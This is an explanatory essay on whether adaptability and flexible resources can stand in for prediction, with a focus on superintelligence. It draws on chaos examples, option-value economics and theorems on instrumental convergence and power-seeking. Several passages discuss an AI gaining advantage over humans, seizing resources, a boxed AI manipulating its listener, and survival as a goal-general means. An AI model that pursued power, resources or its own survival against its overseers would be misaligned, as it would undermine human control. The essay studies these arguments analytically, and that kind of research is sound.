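# General Intelligence and Flexible Resources as a Substitute for Predicting the Future

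## What is the argument that adapting can replace predicting?

People and organisations can cope with an uncertain future by predicting what is coming and preparing for it, or by adapting, which means keeping some slack and responding once it has come. For example, a farmer can plant a drought-resistant crop after reading a seasonal forecast, or keep the same money in the bank to spend on whatever the season turns out to need. Most plans combine prediction and adaptation.

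Whether adapting can replace predicting has become important in the debate about superintelligence, meaning an AI system whose cognitive abilities far exceed those of any human. Some things are impossible to forecast, however clever the forecaster. If power over the future depends on forecasting it, those limits would hold a superintelligence fairly close to the level of well-informed humans. If adapting is enough, the limits matter much less, and a system that responded to each event better than everyone else could gain a lasting advantage. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) that humans would face no great disadvantage against a hostile AI if they are already near the best possible level at the skills that count, but a serious one if they are far below it.

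### The premises

*Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) describes two people travelling to an airport by bus, only one of whom has money for a taxi if the bus breaks down. A *state* is one full way the relevant part of the world could turn out. The bus runs in one state and breaks down in another. An *unforeseen contingency* is a state the traveller has not thought of when setting out, not one the traveller has considered and judged impossible. The taxi money is a *reserve*, meaning resources kept uncommitted so that their owner can use them once the state is known. A *commitment* is a choice that is hard or impossible to reverse, such as buying a non-refundable ticket for one train.

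Money is also a *fungible resource*, one that its owner can exchange for or turn into many others. Energy and computing power are further examples. *General capability* is the ability to work out good responses across many kinds of problem, including new ones. The taxi money works whether or not the traveller ever pictured the breakdown, and the whole argument turns on this feature of reserves. It runs as follows:

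1. No intelligence, however great, can predict far ahead in chaotic systems, and many of the systems that matter are chaotic.
2. Success therefore depends on responding well when an event arrives.
3. General capability finds a good response, even to an unforeseen contingency.
4. Fungible resources carry the response out.
5. So a superhuman agent that has both can prevail without long-range forecasts.

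Chaos alone does not establish that success depends on how an agent responds, because an unforeseeable event can also leave no time to react. The earlier steps also don't establish that the agent will "prevail". They show at most that it does well, and it could still lose to a rival that does better.

No single text states the whole argument, but Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) comes closest on capability. Sotala starts from the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence's objection that uncertainty about the future grows so fast that, past some horizon, extra computing power stops helping. Sotala accepts that no AI could make one plan that allows for every possibility, but points out that human experts do not work that way either. Firefighters, for example, build up mental representations that let them recognise a situation, know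 which cues to watch and mentally test an option or two. Sotala argues that an AI with a larger working memory and faster learning could do this better, and so could adapt and react to new situations faster than its human adversaries, even without a "single superplan for world conquest".

Some of the support comes from Philip Tetlock's research on human forecasters, which he wrote up with Dan Gardner. They had no evidence that even the best forecasters could have foreseen the attacks of 11 September 2001, but they had plenty that such people could answer the questions that came next, such as whether the United States would threaten military action if the Taliban refused to hand over Osama bin Laden. This supports the idea that a surprising event can have predictable consequences. But Sotala also reports from the same body of research that expertise grows only where the environment offers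 stable cues and prompt feedback. In long-range political forecasting, the experts Tetlock studied did no better than newspaper readers. The first people to respond to an unprecedented event may have had very little to learn from.

Levinstein and Rushing come closest to making this argument about resources. They examine the claim that advanced AI would seek power, and they distinguish control over the resources that humans care about from goal robust power, which means being in a position to reach a goal across a wide variety of future events. A chess player who takes the centre of the board early gains goal robust power without knowing which moves will follow. Money did the same for the traveller by making it possible to change plans. Levinstein and Rushing add that what confers this power depends on the goal and on the agent's other abilities. Money does little for someone who wants to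 be a Catholic monk, and a car gets its owner to work on time only if the owner can drive. They therefore stay agnostic on whether an AI would seize resources from humans.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a more general reason to think that resources help. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, certain means, such as resources and survival, help with almost any final goal. John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, quotes the thesis in full, which covers "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". That range need not include every situation, so the thesis allows for events in which the usual resources are no use.

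In *Understanding is a Poor Substitute for Convexity (Antifragility)*, Taleb (2012) makes an older, related argument that isn't about AI. He argues that convexity drives discovery, rather than luck or direction from formal science. Payoffs are convex when favourable surprises bring more than unfavourable ones of the same size take away. Someone with convex payoffs gains from variation without having to know its direction in advance.

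### Chaos and the ceiling on skill

A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about it grow exponentially with time. AI Impacts analyzed a simplified pinball table with three round discs of radius 2 cm set 5 cm apart, no friction and perfect bounces. If the ball's path is off by a tiny distance, the ball hits the curved disc at a slightly different angle. Reflection doubles the error in the angle, and the two possible paths spread apart on the way to the next disc. The error in position therefore grows at each bounce by a factor of at least 2L/R, where L is the gap and R the radius, which here is 2 × 5 / 2 = 5.

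An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows over 12 bounces by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. The error is then 2.4 cm, more than the radius of a disc, so a ball aimed at the centre of a disc may miss it. More precise aim adds few predictable bounces. Improving precision ten-thousandfold, from a thousandth of a millimetre to the size of an atom, adds fewer than six. Beyond that, quantum mechanics limits prediction, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain.

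Heninger and Johnson (2023) concluded from cases like this, in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, that chaotic systems offer diminishing returns to intelligence, because an agent that cannot make better predictions has less to plan with. Weather simulations are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. Heninger and Johnson allow that the statistics of chaotic motion are often predictable even when the motion itself is not, though in some systems the statistics also shift unpredictably. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some human behaviour impossible to predict, which would make people harder to manipulate.

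The claim that chaos limits prediction does rule out one kind of story about superintelligence. In it, an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice with the next person, and a long chain of consequences ends in the AI's victory. No intelligence could plan such a chain, because a chaotic system somewhere along it would destroy the information needed to predict the later steps.

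Whether chaos also limits what an agent can achieve is a separate question, and people have used the pinball example to argue both sides. AI Impacts points out that professional players avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball on a flipper and sending it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. Heninger sees this as a limit on skill, since the players have to give up on part of the game. In the comments on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, the version of the article on the forum LessWrong, one reader argues at length that it refutes the article. The commenter objects that the calculation concerns a ball that nobody touches, and that a limit of 1,200 bounces instead of 12 would not have changed the conclusion about skill. Another reader relayed the observation that professionals can play for days without losing a ball, until they tire.

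A capable system with a goal would likewise look for a plan that does not rely on unpredictable things. In the extreme case, an agent chooses between an action that leads to total chaos and one that earns the greatest possible reward. It takes the second without needing to know anything about the chaos. This is a good reply wherever such a plan exists, but an agent in the wider world has no guarantee of one, whereas a pinball designer puts ramps on the table on purpose.

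Control can also replace prediction. According to the LessWrong critique, faster control, better prediction and stronger intervention can substitute for one another. The hot plasma in an experimental fusion reactor is extremely chaotic and would disperse within milliseconds, but control systems hold it together by reacting very fast, without being very sophisticated. An upside-down pendulum stays upright without forecasting if its pivot vibrates quickly enough. AI Impacts similarly concedes that people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds, provided that they adjust what they do every day as new uncertainties grow.

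This sort of control requires continual contact with the system, through sensors and machinery that act faster than the errors grow. An agent that intervenes only once gets no benefit from it. The reply makes up for the agent's inability to forecast by giving it more work and more equipment, so it depends heavily on the premise about resources. Another contributor to the same thread illustrated this dependence with the board game Go, saying that even an infinitely intelligent player would lose to an average human who started with enough extra stones.

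Finally, the objection from chaos also applies to humans. If unpredictability were enough to defeat long-term plans, it would have defeated the plans that took people to the moon. Chaos keeps a superintelligence near the human level only if humans have already found almost all the predictable structure there is, which is very hard to show. AI Impacts does not claim that they have. In a 2023 page, it acknowledges that intelligence gives some advantage even under chaos and that humans are bad at many things that do not seem inherently unpredictable. For these reasons, it doubts Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's conclusion that, because long-term planning is difficult, humans with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

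Neither side expects any intelligence to make detailed long-range forecasts of chaotic systems. They disagree about how often success requires such forecasts, and a calculation about pinball cannot settle that.

### How much prediction adapting still needs

In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the example of Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than they are. A human opponent cannot predict its moves, since anyone who could would play at least as well as it does, but can easily predict that it will win. Similarly, they argue, the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict what it will do and the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its goals.

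Stockfish searches many moves ahead, so its victories do not show that a player can win without foresight. In this example, only the human lacks a forecast. Sotala's use of games supports the argument better, because expert players cannot compute a winning strategy from the first move and still win by handling each position better than a novice would. Even so, chess is an easy setting for an adaptive agent. Both sides start with equal material, and the rules never change. The rules also generate every position that could arise, so a surprising move is never an unforeseen contingency in the full sense.

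If strong players adapt partly by looking a short way ahead, how far ahead does an adaptive agent have to see? *Prediction* (2018), by the economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen, addresses this with a model. In each period, a decision-maker chooses a number and loses more the further it lies from the best choice for current conditions, which keep changing. The decision-maker also loses ½αd² for changing the number by d, where α sets how heavily changes are penalized. A jump of ten units in one period therefore loses 50α, while ten steps of one unit lose 5α in total, so early warning helps by allowing gradual change. The decision-maker receives new forecasts for all future periods in every period, and Millner and Heyen can vary the accuracy of the forecasts separately for each distance ahead.

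"Prediction: The Long and the Short of It" found that short-run accuracy is often more valuable than long-run accuracy, even when adjustment is costly, long-run uncertainty is large and the decision-maker cares a lot about the future. If adjustment costs nothing, short-run accuracy is a perfect substitute for long-run accuracy. This is because today's long run will later become the short run, and a new forecast will be available by then.

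The most defensible form of the argument is that an agent may have little need for distant forecasts if it can adjust easily and see a little way ahead. Millner and Heyen's model favors adaptation in some respects, however. Its environment changes independently of what the decision-maker does, and the decision-maker can always reach any position at some cost. Millner and Heyen exclude one-shot decisions, in which a fixed time separates the action from its outcome. The American Economic Association's summary of their work, *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), gives the example of farmers, who choose a crop at the start of the season and cannot swap it when the weather turns a couple of months later. They can buy grain from someone else by then, but they cannot go back and plant earlier. One can calculate how reliable a forecast must be for planting to be better than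 holding back.

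## How much foresight is flexibility worth?

A farmer who delays planting gives up a season's growth for the chance to act on better information. Economists study this tradeoff with a two-date model in which an agent makes a first choice, receives some information, and then chooses again from a *menu*, the set of actions the first choice left open.

*Liquidity Preference and Information* (Kapur 2010) defines one position as at least as liquid as another if its menu contains everything on the other's menu. Cash is more liquid than a factory, because a person with cash can still build the factory, while a person who has built it cannot easily get the cash back. This definition doesn't rank every pair of positions. A steel mill and a cannery each leave open something that the other rules out, so neither is more liquid. Attempts to rank every pair with a single number have gone badly. The economists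 Steven Lippman and John McCall measured an asset's liquidity by how long its owner should expect to take to sell it. By their measure, an asset can become more liquid when finding buyers costs more, because the owner gives up sooner and accepts a low price.

### What a position is worth

Kapur writes the value of a first choice a as

V(a, σ) = u₁(a) + Σₛ q(s) · v₂(a, s)

Here u₁(a) is the immediate payoff of choice a. The agent expects information σ, which arrives as a signal s that rules out some of the states, and q(s) is the probability of receiving that signal. The term v₂(a, s) is the best expected payoff the agent can get from the menu B(a) after seeing s. The value of a position is therefore its immediate payoff plus the average, over all possible signals, of the best expected payoff available next.

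More detailed signals can raise the expected value of holding cash, but not that of an irreversible investment. An agent with cash can ignore the extra detail and choose as it would have before, so it cannot end up worse off on average, and it ends up better off if some of the detail would change its choice. An agent that has made an irreversible investment will do the same thing whatever it learns, so its expected payoff does not change. Kapur proves a similar result for an agent that chooses how much cash to keep, provided that each further unit it spends later adds no more value than the one before.

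Suppose an agent has 100 units of resources, and one of three equally likely states, A, B or C, will occur. Committing the units to one state now yields 150 if that state occurs and 30 if it does not. Holding the units and converting them once the agent knows the state yields 120. These returns could arise if an early investment earns 30 in the first period whatever happens, and any investment earns another 120 in the second period if it suits the state. An agent that holds the units gets nothing if it converts them for the wrong state or never converts them.

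| What the agent learns before its second choice | Commit to A now | Hold, then convert |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 40 |
| Whether or not the state is A | 70 | 80 |
| Exactly which state it is | 70 | 120 |

In the middle row, the holder learns one time in three that the state is A and gets 120. Otherwise it has to guess between B and C, which is worth 60 on average, so its position is worth 1/3 × 120 + 2/3 × 60 = 80. The committed agent gets 70 in every row because it can't act on the news.

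### Break-even foresight

So far the agent has had no idea which state is coming. If it can forecast the right state with probability p, committing now is worth 150p + 30(1 − p), or 30 + 120p. This is more than the 120 it gets by waiting with a reserve only when p exceeds 0.75. This threshold is the agent's *break-even foresight*.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) contains a rule that gives the same figure. According to its abstract, an investor should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it costs more than the information gained by waiting is worth. In the example, an agent that waits forgoes the 30 that an early investment would have earned. It also avoids a mismatch, which would lose it 120 and happens with probability 1 − p. The agent should therefore commit when 30 is greater than 120(1 − p), which means when p is above 0.75.

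An agent that guesses blindly and commits gets 70 on average, and one with perfect foresight gets 150. The holder of flexible resources gets 120 without any ability to forecast, so flexibility provides five-eighths of the gain that perfect foresight would provide over a blind guess.

Holding compares more favourably as the number of possible states grows. With a hundred equally likely states instead of three, a blind guess is right one time in a hundred, but break-even foresight is still 0.75, so the forecaster has to improve on chance by much more. The holder still gets 120, as long as it has the general capability to recognise whichever state occurs and find a response to it.

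Hedging removes the risk but does no better on average than guessing. An agent that splits its units equally between the three states gets 50 from the third that fits and 10 from each of the others, for a certain total of 70. The holder gets 50 more because it waits and then puts all of its units into the right state.

An agent that dislikes risk needs even more foresight before it commits. If doubling its resources would help it as much as halving them would hurt it, break-even foresight rises from 0.75 to about 0.86.

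These figures are not estimates for the real world. Break-even foresight in the example is 1 minus the ratio of early earnings to the payoff from a good match, or 1 − 30/120 = 0.75. If early investments earned 90 instead of 30, it would fall to 0.25, and even an agent guessing at random should commit. The example also has only one period of waiting, so it leaves out the carrying cost that builds up when an agent keeps a reserve for years.

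### Three conditions

The holder's 120 depends on things that are easy to overlook because the example simply grants them.

Flexibility helps only if the holder learns something new before converting. Otherwise, it must convert based on its original forecast and gets 120p. At every level of skill, that is 30 less than the committed agent gets.

Sometimes the agent can only learn by committing. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, finds that the usual case for waiting can disappear when a decision-maker gets new information only by making an irreversible commitment, such as releasing genetically modified organisms. How much this matters depends on how small the first step can be. In the 100-unit example, suppose that the agent could learn the state by committing just 10 units to a guess. Those 10 units would return 7 on average, and the other 90 would return 108 after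 conversion, for a total of 115. A small trial therefore keeps most of the value of flexibility. But an organism that spreads after its release does not allow a small trial, so no one can learn what it does in the wild without releasing it.

The information also has to arrive before the response is due. Suppose it arrives in time with probability r, and the holder otherwise falls back on its forecast. Waiting then prevents a mismatch only when the forecast is wrong and the news is on time, so it is worth 120 · r · (1 − p). Setting this equal to 30 gives break-even foresight of 1 − 1/(4r). With r = 1 this is 0.75, as before. With r = 0.5 it is 0.5, and with r = 0.375 it is one-third, at which point a blind guess does as well as a reserve. A modest chance of late news removes much of the advantage of holding, so an agent that relies on adapting should care a great deal about early detection.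 Millner and Heyen's finding that short-range forecasts can replace long-range ones also depends on timely information, since their decision-maker always receives the short-range forecast before it has to act.

Finally, the menu has to contain a good response. Kapur's definition compares menus by whether one contains the other. The larger menu is never worse, but its extra options may all be useless. Suppose nothing on the holder's menu works in state C, while an early commitment to C would still have worked. The holder then gets 120 in only two of the three states, or 80 on average, and always committing beats always holding once p exceeds about 0.42. Reserves that become unusable in a crisis would have this effect.

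### From Keynes to Jones and Ostroy

The idea that liquidity helps people cope with ignorance is much older than the model. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes ranked assets by how sure owners could be of turning them into money quickly without a loss. That definition combines speed and certainty, and economists have struggled ever since to turn it into one measurable property.

In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) later asked why anyone sane would store wealth as money, which earns nothing, when almost every other way of storing it yields interest or profit. He answered that people hold money because they distrust their own calculations about the future, and that the premium they demand for parting with it measures how uneasy they are. The agent in the example demands a premium of this kind. Without a forecast, it will not give up its reserve for a prize of 150. It would need a prize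 of 300, because committing would then average (300 + 30 + 30)/3 = 120.

Keynes would not have accepted the rest of the example so readily. He used "uncertainty" for questions such as whether there would be a European war or what copper would cost in twenty years, for which he thought there was no scientific basis for any probability. Roulette did not count, because its odds are known. An agent facing one of his questions can work out that it needs p to be above 0.75, but it has no p to compare with that figure. This favours holding in one respect, because the agent can know that its reserve is worth 120 without trusting its forecasts. But that value depends on the three conditions, and if the agent is ignorant about those as well, holding the reserve is also a gamble.

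In a 1933 paper, the British economist John Hicks stressed Frank Knight's point that people with perfect foresight would not want to hold cash. *Hicks on Time and Money* (Leijonhufvud, 1984) traces how this developed into Hicks's 1974 view that liquidity "is not a property of a single choice" but of a sequence of choices, made by someone who expects to know more later. Hicks therefore added a category to the usual two of known and unknown, for things that are unknown now but will become known in time. A reserve is useful only against this last kind of uncertainty, because its holder learns nothing by waiting about things that will never become known.

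Leijonhufvud also argues that flexibility is the wrong approach when people can list everything that might happen, because they can then agree in advance what to do in each case. In the extreme version of this idea, the model of Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu, everyone signs contracts covering every contingency at the beginning of time, which leaves no decisions to make afterwards and no natural role for money. Where people cannot list the contingencies or anticipate what they will be like, Leijonhufvud thinks they should keep some flexibility.

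The two-period model is also a poor guide to unforeseen contingencies, because calculating V(a, σ) requires listing the states, their probabilities and the signals beforehand. Leijonhufvud notes that people who know they will learn something, but cannot say even in terms of probabilities what it will be, do not fit easily into the standard mathematics of choice. People facing unforeseen contingencies are in that position. The formula that supports holding reserves therefore does not apply where the case for them is supposed to be strongest.

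David Kreps's *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979) examines how a taste for flexibility shows up in someone's choices. It studies a person who chooses among sets of options, knowing that they will later pick one item from the chosen set. Someone who already knows what they want should value a set by its best item, so adding worse items should not make the set more valuable to them. A person who values flexibility can strictly prefer the combination of two sets to either set alone, like a diner who would rather book a restaurant that serves both fish and meat than one that serves only fish or only meat. Kreps proves that, under certain conditions, such a person chooses as if they were uncertain about their own future tastes. An observer can therefore detect a demand for flexibility from the diner's choices, without asking them to list the moods they might be in.

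In *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, Jones and Ostroy (1984) combined these ideas into a model of sequential decisions. They linked the value of flexibility to how much information the agent expects to receive, and used the result to explain why people hold money and delay irreversible investments. By then, the theory seemed to support the rule that the more an agent expects to learn, the more flexible it should be now.

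### When better information favours commitment

The rule holds in simple cases. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, considers a planner deciding how much farmland to pave for highways, which cannot be turned back into farms. The more the planner expects to learn before paving again, the less land the planner should pave now. But Epstein also considers a consumer deciding how much to spend, and finds that the prospect of better information can raise or lower spending, even though money spent today limits what the consumer can do later. Arrow, who thought the rule intuitively reasonable, later remarked that it was "rather hard" to define its concepts rigorously and get definite results.

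Salanié and Treich (2009) show in *Option Value and Flexibility* that the rule fails for most payoff functions. Whether better information shifts the first choice one way or the other can depend on the agent's prior beliefs or on the kind of information it expects.

Much of the rule's apparent strength came from how economists had modelled irreversibility. In the classic example, a landowner decides how much of a forest to cut down without yet knowing its ecological value. The landowner can cut more later but can never restore what was cut, and so should cut less now if better information is on the way. Salanié and Treich instead assume that going back is possible at a cost that rises smoothly. The effect of information then depends on how the curvature of the cost function changes, which a landowner is unlikely to know. They also find that Jones and Ostroy's explanation for holding money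 depends on limits to how much an investor can own of each asset other than money. Without those limits, and with a cost that depends only on how much the investor trades, the prospect of information has no effect on the portfolio.

A firm that builds a plant now and hires workers later can have reason to build a larger plant if it will learn the price of its product before hiring. Suppose that output rises with the square root of the number of workers. The best profit from a plant of a given size is then proportional to the square of the price the firm expects when it hires. If the price is equally likely to be 5 or 15, a firm that hires before learning it expects 10, so its expected profit is proportional to 100. A firm that learns the price first earns an amount proportional to 25 half the time and 225 the other half, which averages 125. Better information therefore raises what every plant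 earns by a quarter. This adds more to a large plant's earnings than to a small one's, so the firm should build a larger plant. Salanié and Treich find that better information leads firms to invest more up front with two of the standard production functions in economics.

Climate policy has cases like this too. Emissions are hard to reverse, but in one common model with quadratic costs and benefits, expecting climate science to improve makes it optimal to emit more today. With other cost and benefit functions, the effect disappears or reverses.

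Salanié and Treich's explanation is that an agent that expects to be well informed also expects to make fewer errors later, so it can accept a first choice that makes errors more harmful. Such choices often look less flexible. A superintelligence that expected to understand events quickly and accurately would therefore not necessarily want to hold a large stock of uncommitted resources. It might do better to build a lot of specialised capacity early and rely on its judgement to run that capacity well. In the example with three states, an agent that commits has nothing left to adjust, so it cannot use what it learns. The firm gains from the news because it can still decide how many workers to hire after it has built the plant.

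## Can anything be useful in every state, including states nobody has listed?

Kapur's formula for the value of a position needs a list of possible signals and a probability for each, but some comparisons between positions need neither. Suppose one cook has eggs and rice, another has eggs, rice and lentils, and neither can lose any food overnight. The cook with lentils can make anything the other can, and so can do at least as well whatever each dish turns out to be worth in the morning.

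In symbols, if menu M contains every action on menu N, then for any payoff function v,

max v(b) over b in M ≥ max v(b) over b in N

It makes no difference whether v comes from a flood, a new tax, or an event nobody has ever described. This is a *dominance* argument, in which one position does at least as well as another however things turn out, so nobody needs to know how likely any outcome is.

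The argument shows that extra money leaves its owner no worse off in any state, including states nobody has listed. It does not show that the money is a *universal option*, a holding that leaves its owner better off in every state. A cook who would have made an omelette anyway gains nothing from having the lentils too.

Dominance also does not rank every pair of positions. In the example with 100 units of resources, an agent that holds 100 units is at least as well placed as one that holds 90, because it can leave ten unused. But holding the units does not dominate committing them to state A. If A occurs, the committed agent gets 150 and the holder gets 120. If an unlisted fourth state occurs, the committed agent gets 30, while the holder still gets 120 if it can find a response. As long as it can find one, the holder does better in every state except A, listed or unlisted. Whether holding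 is the better choice therefore depends on how likely A is, which the agent has to forecast.

### Events that nobody thought of

An unforeseen contingency is an event someone has not thought of, which is different from one they have considered and given zero probability. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, distinguish the two by what happens when someone is told that the event might or might not happen. The remark gives no information about how likely the event is, so it changes nothing for a person who had already given it zero probability. But it can change what a person does if they had not thought of the event, even if they were capable of imagining it, because it brings the event to mind.

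A basketball fan may not know how Vancouver did against Sacramento last season, but the fan knows that this is a gap, because anyone who follows the league can run through the list of teams. It may never have occurred to the same fan that the league could put a team in Toulouse. The fan doesn't know whether that will happen and doesn't notice not knowing. Dekel and colleagues showed that standard models of knowledge cannot represent this second kind of ignorance in any useful way. Such models use a single list of states both for how the world could be and for how the agent thinks it could be, but the fan's list leaves out some of the states that are possible.

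The distinction matters when deciding how much flexibility to keep. One advantage of short contracts over long ones is that the near future is easier to anticipate. Someone who gave every distant surprise a probability of zero would not see this advantage, because they would see no harm in leaving those surprises out of a contract. Similarly, an agent has a reason to hold a reserve against states missing from its list only if it knows the list is incomplete.

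Many unforeseen contingencies do no harm. A commuter with a good estimate of how long each route takes loses nothing by not having thought of every building site or ambulance that might cause a delay. Unforeseen events cause trouble when they change which action is best, as in an example that Dekel and colleagues use throughout their survey. An agent can spend its money on an umbrella, save it, or invest it in Haiti, with the following payoffs.

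| What happens | Buy umbrella | Save | Invest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, revolution in Haiti | 5 | 0 | −100 |
| Rain, no revolution | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| No rain, revolution in Haiti | 6 | 8 | −100 |
| No rain, no revolution | 6 | 8 | 10 |

The agent has thought about the weather but not about a revolution. It knows what the umbrella and the savings will be worth in each kind of weather, but it isn't clear what it should write in the column for investing. One proposal is that it tacitly assumes there will be no revolution, so it writes 10 in both rows and invests. This is often the same as giving a revolution zero probability. Another proposal, by the economist Paolo Ghirardato, is that it keeps both possible results, −100 and 10, and weights them by how pessimistic it is. If the weight on the worse result is α, investing is worth 10 − 110α. Saving is worth 8 in dry weather, so a weight of 2%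 is enough to put the agent off investing. But this only works if the agent already knows that a loss of 100 is possible. Ghirardato takes that knowledge as given and does not explain how anyone could infer it from the agent's behaviour.

In 1970 the decision theorist Peter Fishburn suggested starting from the actions instead of the events, and defining a state as a list of payoffs, one for each action. If the actions are buying, saving and investing, in that order, then (5, 0, −100) and (6, 8, 10) are both states. So is (2, 9, 40), although no combination of weather and politics in the table produces it. The list of states includes every possible triple of numbers, so it covers any event that only changes what the three actions are worth. For example, it includes the revolution that the agent never considered, as a triple with a large negative third number.

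The dominance argument covers states that nobody has listed because it depends only on the payoffs of the available actions. If the payoffs from buying, saving and a third action are (2, 9, 40), an agent that can take any of the three gets 40 and one that can only buy or save gets 9. If they are (5, 0, −100), both get 5. The agent with more actions never does worse, whatever the three payoffs are. Epstein, Marinacci and Seo (2007), in *Coarse contingencies and ambiguity*, similarly remark that only payoffs ultimately matter, not physical events as such.

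An event that ruled out investing for everyone would fit too, as a triple with a very low third number. Fishburn's states leave out events that make the same action worth different amounts to different agents because of what else they could have done, so the dominance argument doesn't cover them.

### What a taste for flexibility reveals

Fishburn's list contains every event but is too big to use. For an agent deciding between three actions, each entry on the list is a triple of payoffs, one for each action. The standard theory of choice would require the agent to rank every possible rule for assigning a payoff to each triple. Nobody could offer the agent most of these rules as real choices, so nobody could test the theory.

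Kreps connected the idea to real choices. In Fishburn's terms, the diner who wants both fish and meat on the menu is allowing for more than one list of payoffs. Kreps assumes that a menu is at least as good as any part of it, so his theorem describes people who already accept the dominance argument and does not show that keeping options open is wise.

People's choices among menus don't always reveal which future payoffs they have in mind. Dekel and colleagues give the example of someone who likes menus of three items better than menus of two, and menus of two better than menus of one, whatever the items are. This person might expect to be in one of three moods, each making a different item worth 1 and the others worth nothing. Or each mood might have a different favourite worth 2 and a different second choice worth 1. Kreps's method adds up the value of the best available item in each mood.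 Menus of one, two and three items total 1, 2 and 3 in the first case, and 3, 5 and 6 in the second. Both cases rank the menus in the same order, so an observer cannot work out which moods the person expects. In later work, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini were able to identify a single set of moods by letting the menus contain lotteries.

Even a single answer would describe only the states the person expects, which may not be the ones that occur. *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (Ahn and Sarver, 2013) compares the menus that people choose with what they later pick from them. Someone who expects to want salad sometimes might go out of their way to find a restaurant that serves both steak and salad, and then order steak every time. Someone else might see no value in having salad on the menu and then order it. Ahn and Sarver treat the second case as evidence that the diner overlooked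 a possible state.

An agent that overlooks a state in this way will also keep too few resources in reserve for it. The dominance argument shows that an extra free option does no harm in an unforeseen state, but not that the agent will see any reason to acquire the option beforehand, especially if that means giving something up.

Epstein and colleagues consider an agent that knows its list is missing details, such as an investor who has identified only some of the factors that affect a portfolio's returns. Even if the investor can put a probability on each factor, this does not settle the probabilities of the returns, because the same factor is compatible with many different returns. In one of their models, the agent therefore considers a set of probability distributions and judges each menu by the one that makes it look worst. The dominance argument still holds, because a larger menu is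 at least as good under every distribution in the set, so its worst case is at least as good too.

### Positions that suit almost any goal

Philosophers and computer scientists have proved more detailed results about which positions give an agent power. These theorems are about unknown goals rather than unknown states. The agent knows its goal and the probabilities of everything that might happen, and only the person trying to predict the agent doesn't know the goal. The theorems are still relevant to adapting to surprises, because an unknown goal and an unknown state both make it uncertain which option will turn out to be best.

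The informal version of this idea is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, that some means help with almost any final goal. The philosopher Tarsney (2025) makes it precise in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* An agent faces a series of choices and chance events with at least three possible final outcomes. Each plan it could follow from any point in the series gives it a *lottery*, a probability for each outcome, so at each point it has a set of lotteries to choose from. The more lotteries in that set, in one of several senses of "more", the more power the agent has.

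Tarsney then draws the agent's goals at random. The draw must not favour any outcome, rule out any range of goals, or produce an agent indifferent between everything. A kind of power is weakly convergent if such an agent is always at least as likely to choose the stronger of two positions as the weaker one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the stronger position, and absolutely convergent if it chooses the stronger position with probability 1.

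| Sense of power | What the stronger position offers | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery in the weaker position, and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery in the weaker position, with room to improve on it in any direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after relabelling the outcomes | Strict |

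Inclusion applies the dominance argument to lotteries instead of actions. Suppose that one position lets an agent pick outcome a or b, and another lets it pick a, b or c. If no two outcomes are equally good, there is a one in three chance that the agent likes c best, in which case it chooses the second position. Otherwise its favourite is available from both positions, and it chooses either with equal probability. So it chooses the second position two times in three.

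Survival and free information both give an agent this kind of power. A dead agent has only one lottery available, and it could have had the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing. Free information can add lotteries but can't remove any, because the agent can always ignore it.

Interiority is a stronger condition. Suppose an agent is stuck with a lottery that gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3, and could move to a position where it can shift up to 0.1 of probability from any outcome to any other. Whatever it wants, it will gain by shifting probability from the outcome it likes least to the one it likes best, so it will move, even at some risk. If it values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0, moving raises its expected value from 0.5 to 0.6, so it should accept up to a 1/6 chance that the attempt leaves it with the worst outcome.

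Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power give an agent this kind of power, insofar as they help it pursue any end. He adds that this involves "quite a bit of idealization". The case for a universal option rests on this same assumption, that a resource can help with everything. His theorem doesn't support the assumption, because it only shows what follows if a resource does help with everything.

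Most real choices close off some possibilities and leave others open, so inclusion and interiority rarely rank them. Tarsney tries to rank more positions by disregarding which outcomes an agent can bring about and looking only at how much control it has. Permuted inclusion does this by relabelling the outcomes, but the result is weaker. One position might offer a single lottery with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for outcomes 1, 2 and 3, while another offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If outcomes 1 and 2 swap names, the single lottery becomes the first of those two, so the second position counts as more powerful. But both of its lotteries make outcome 2 more likely than outcome 1, so an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 will take the single lottery, an agent with the opposite preference will take the choice of two, and the two preferences are equally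 likely.

Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals are more likely to choose. His proof uses two positions, which are easiest to follow with three outcomes. In one, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other two with probability 1/2 each. In the other, it can raise any one outcome to probability 3/5, leaving the other two with 1/5 each.

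| How the agent values the three outcomes | Eliminate one | Boost one |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased: 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Demanding: 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

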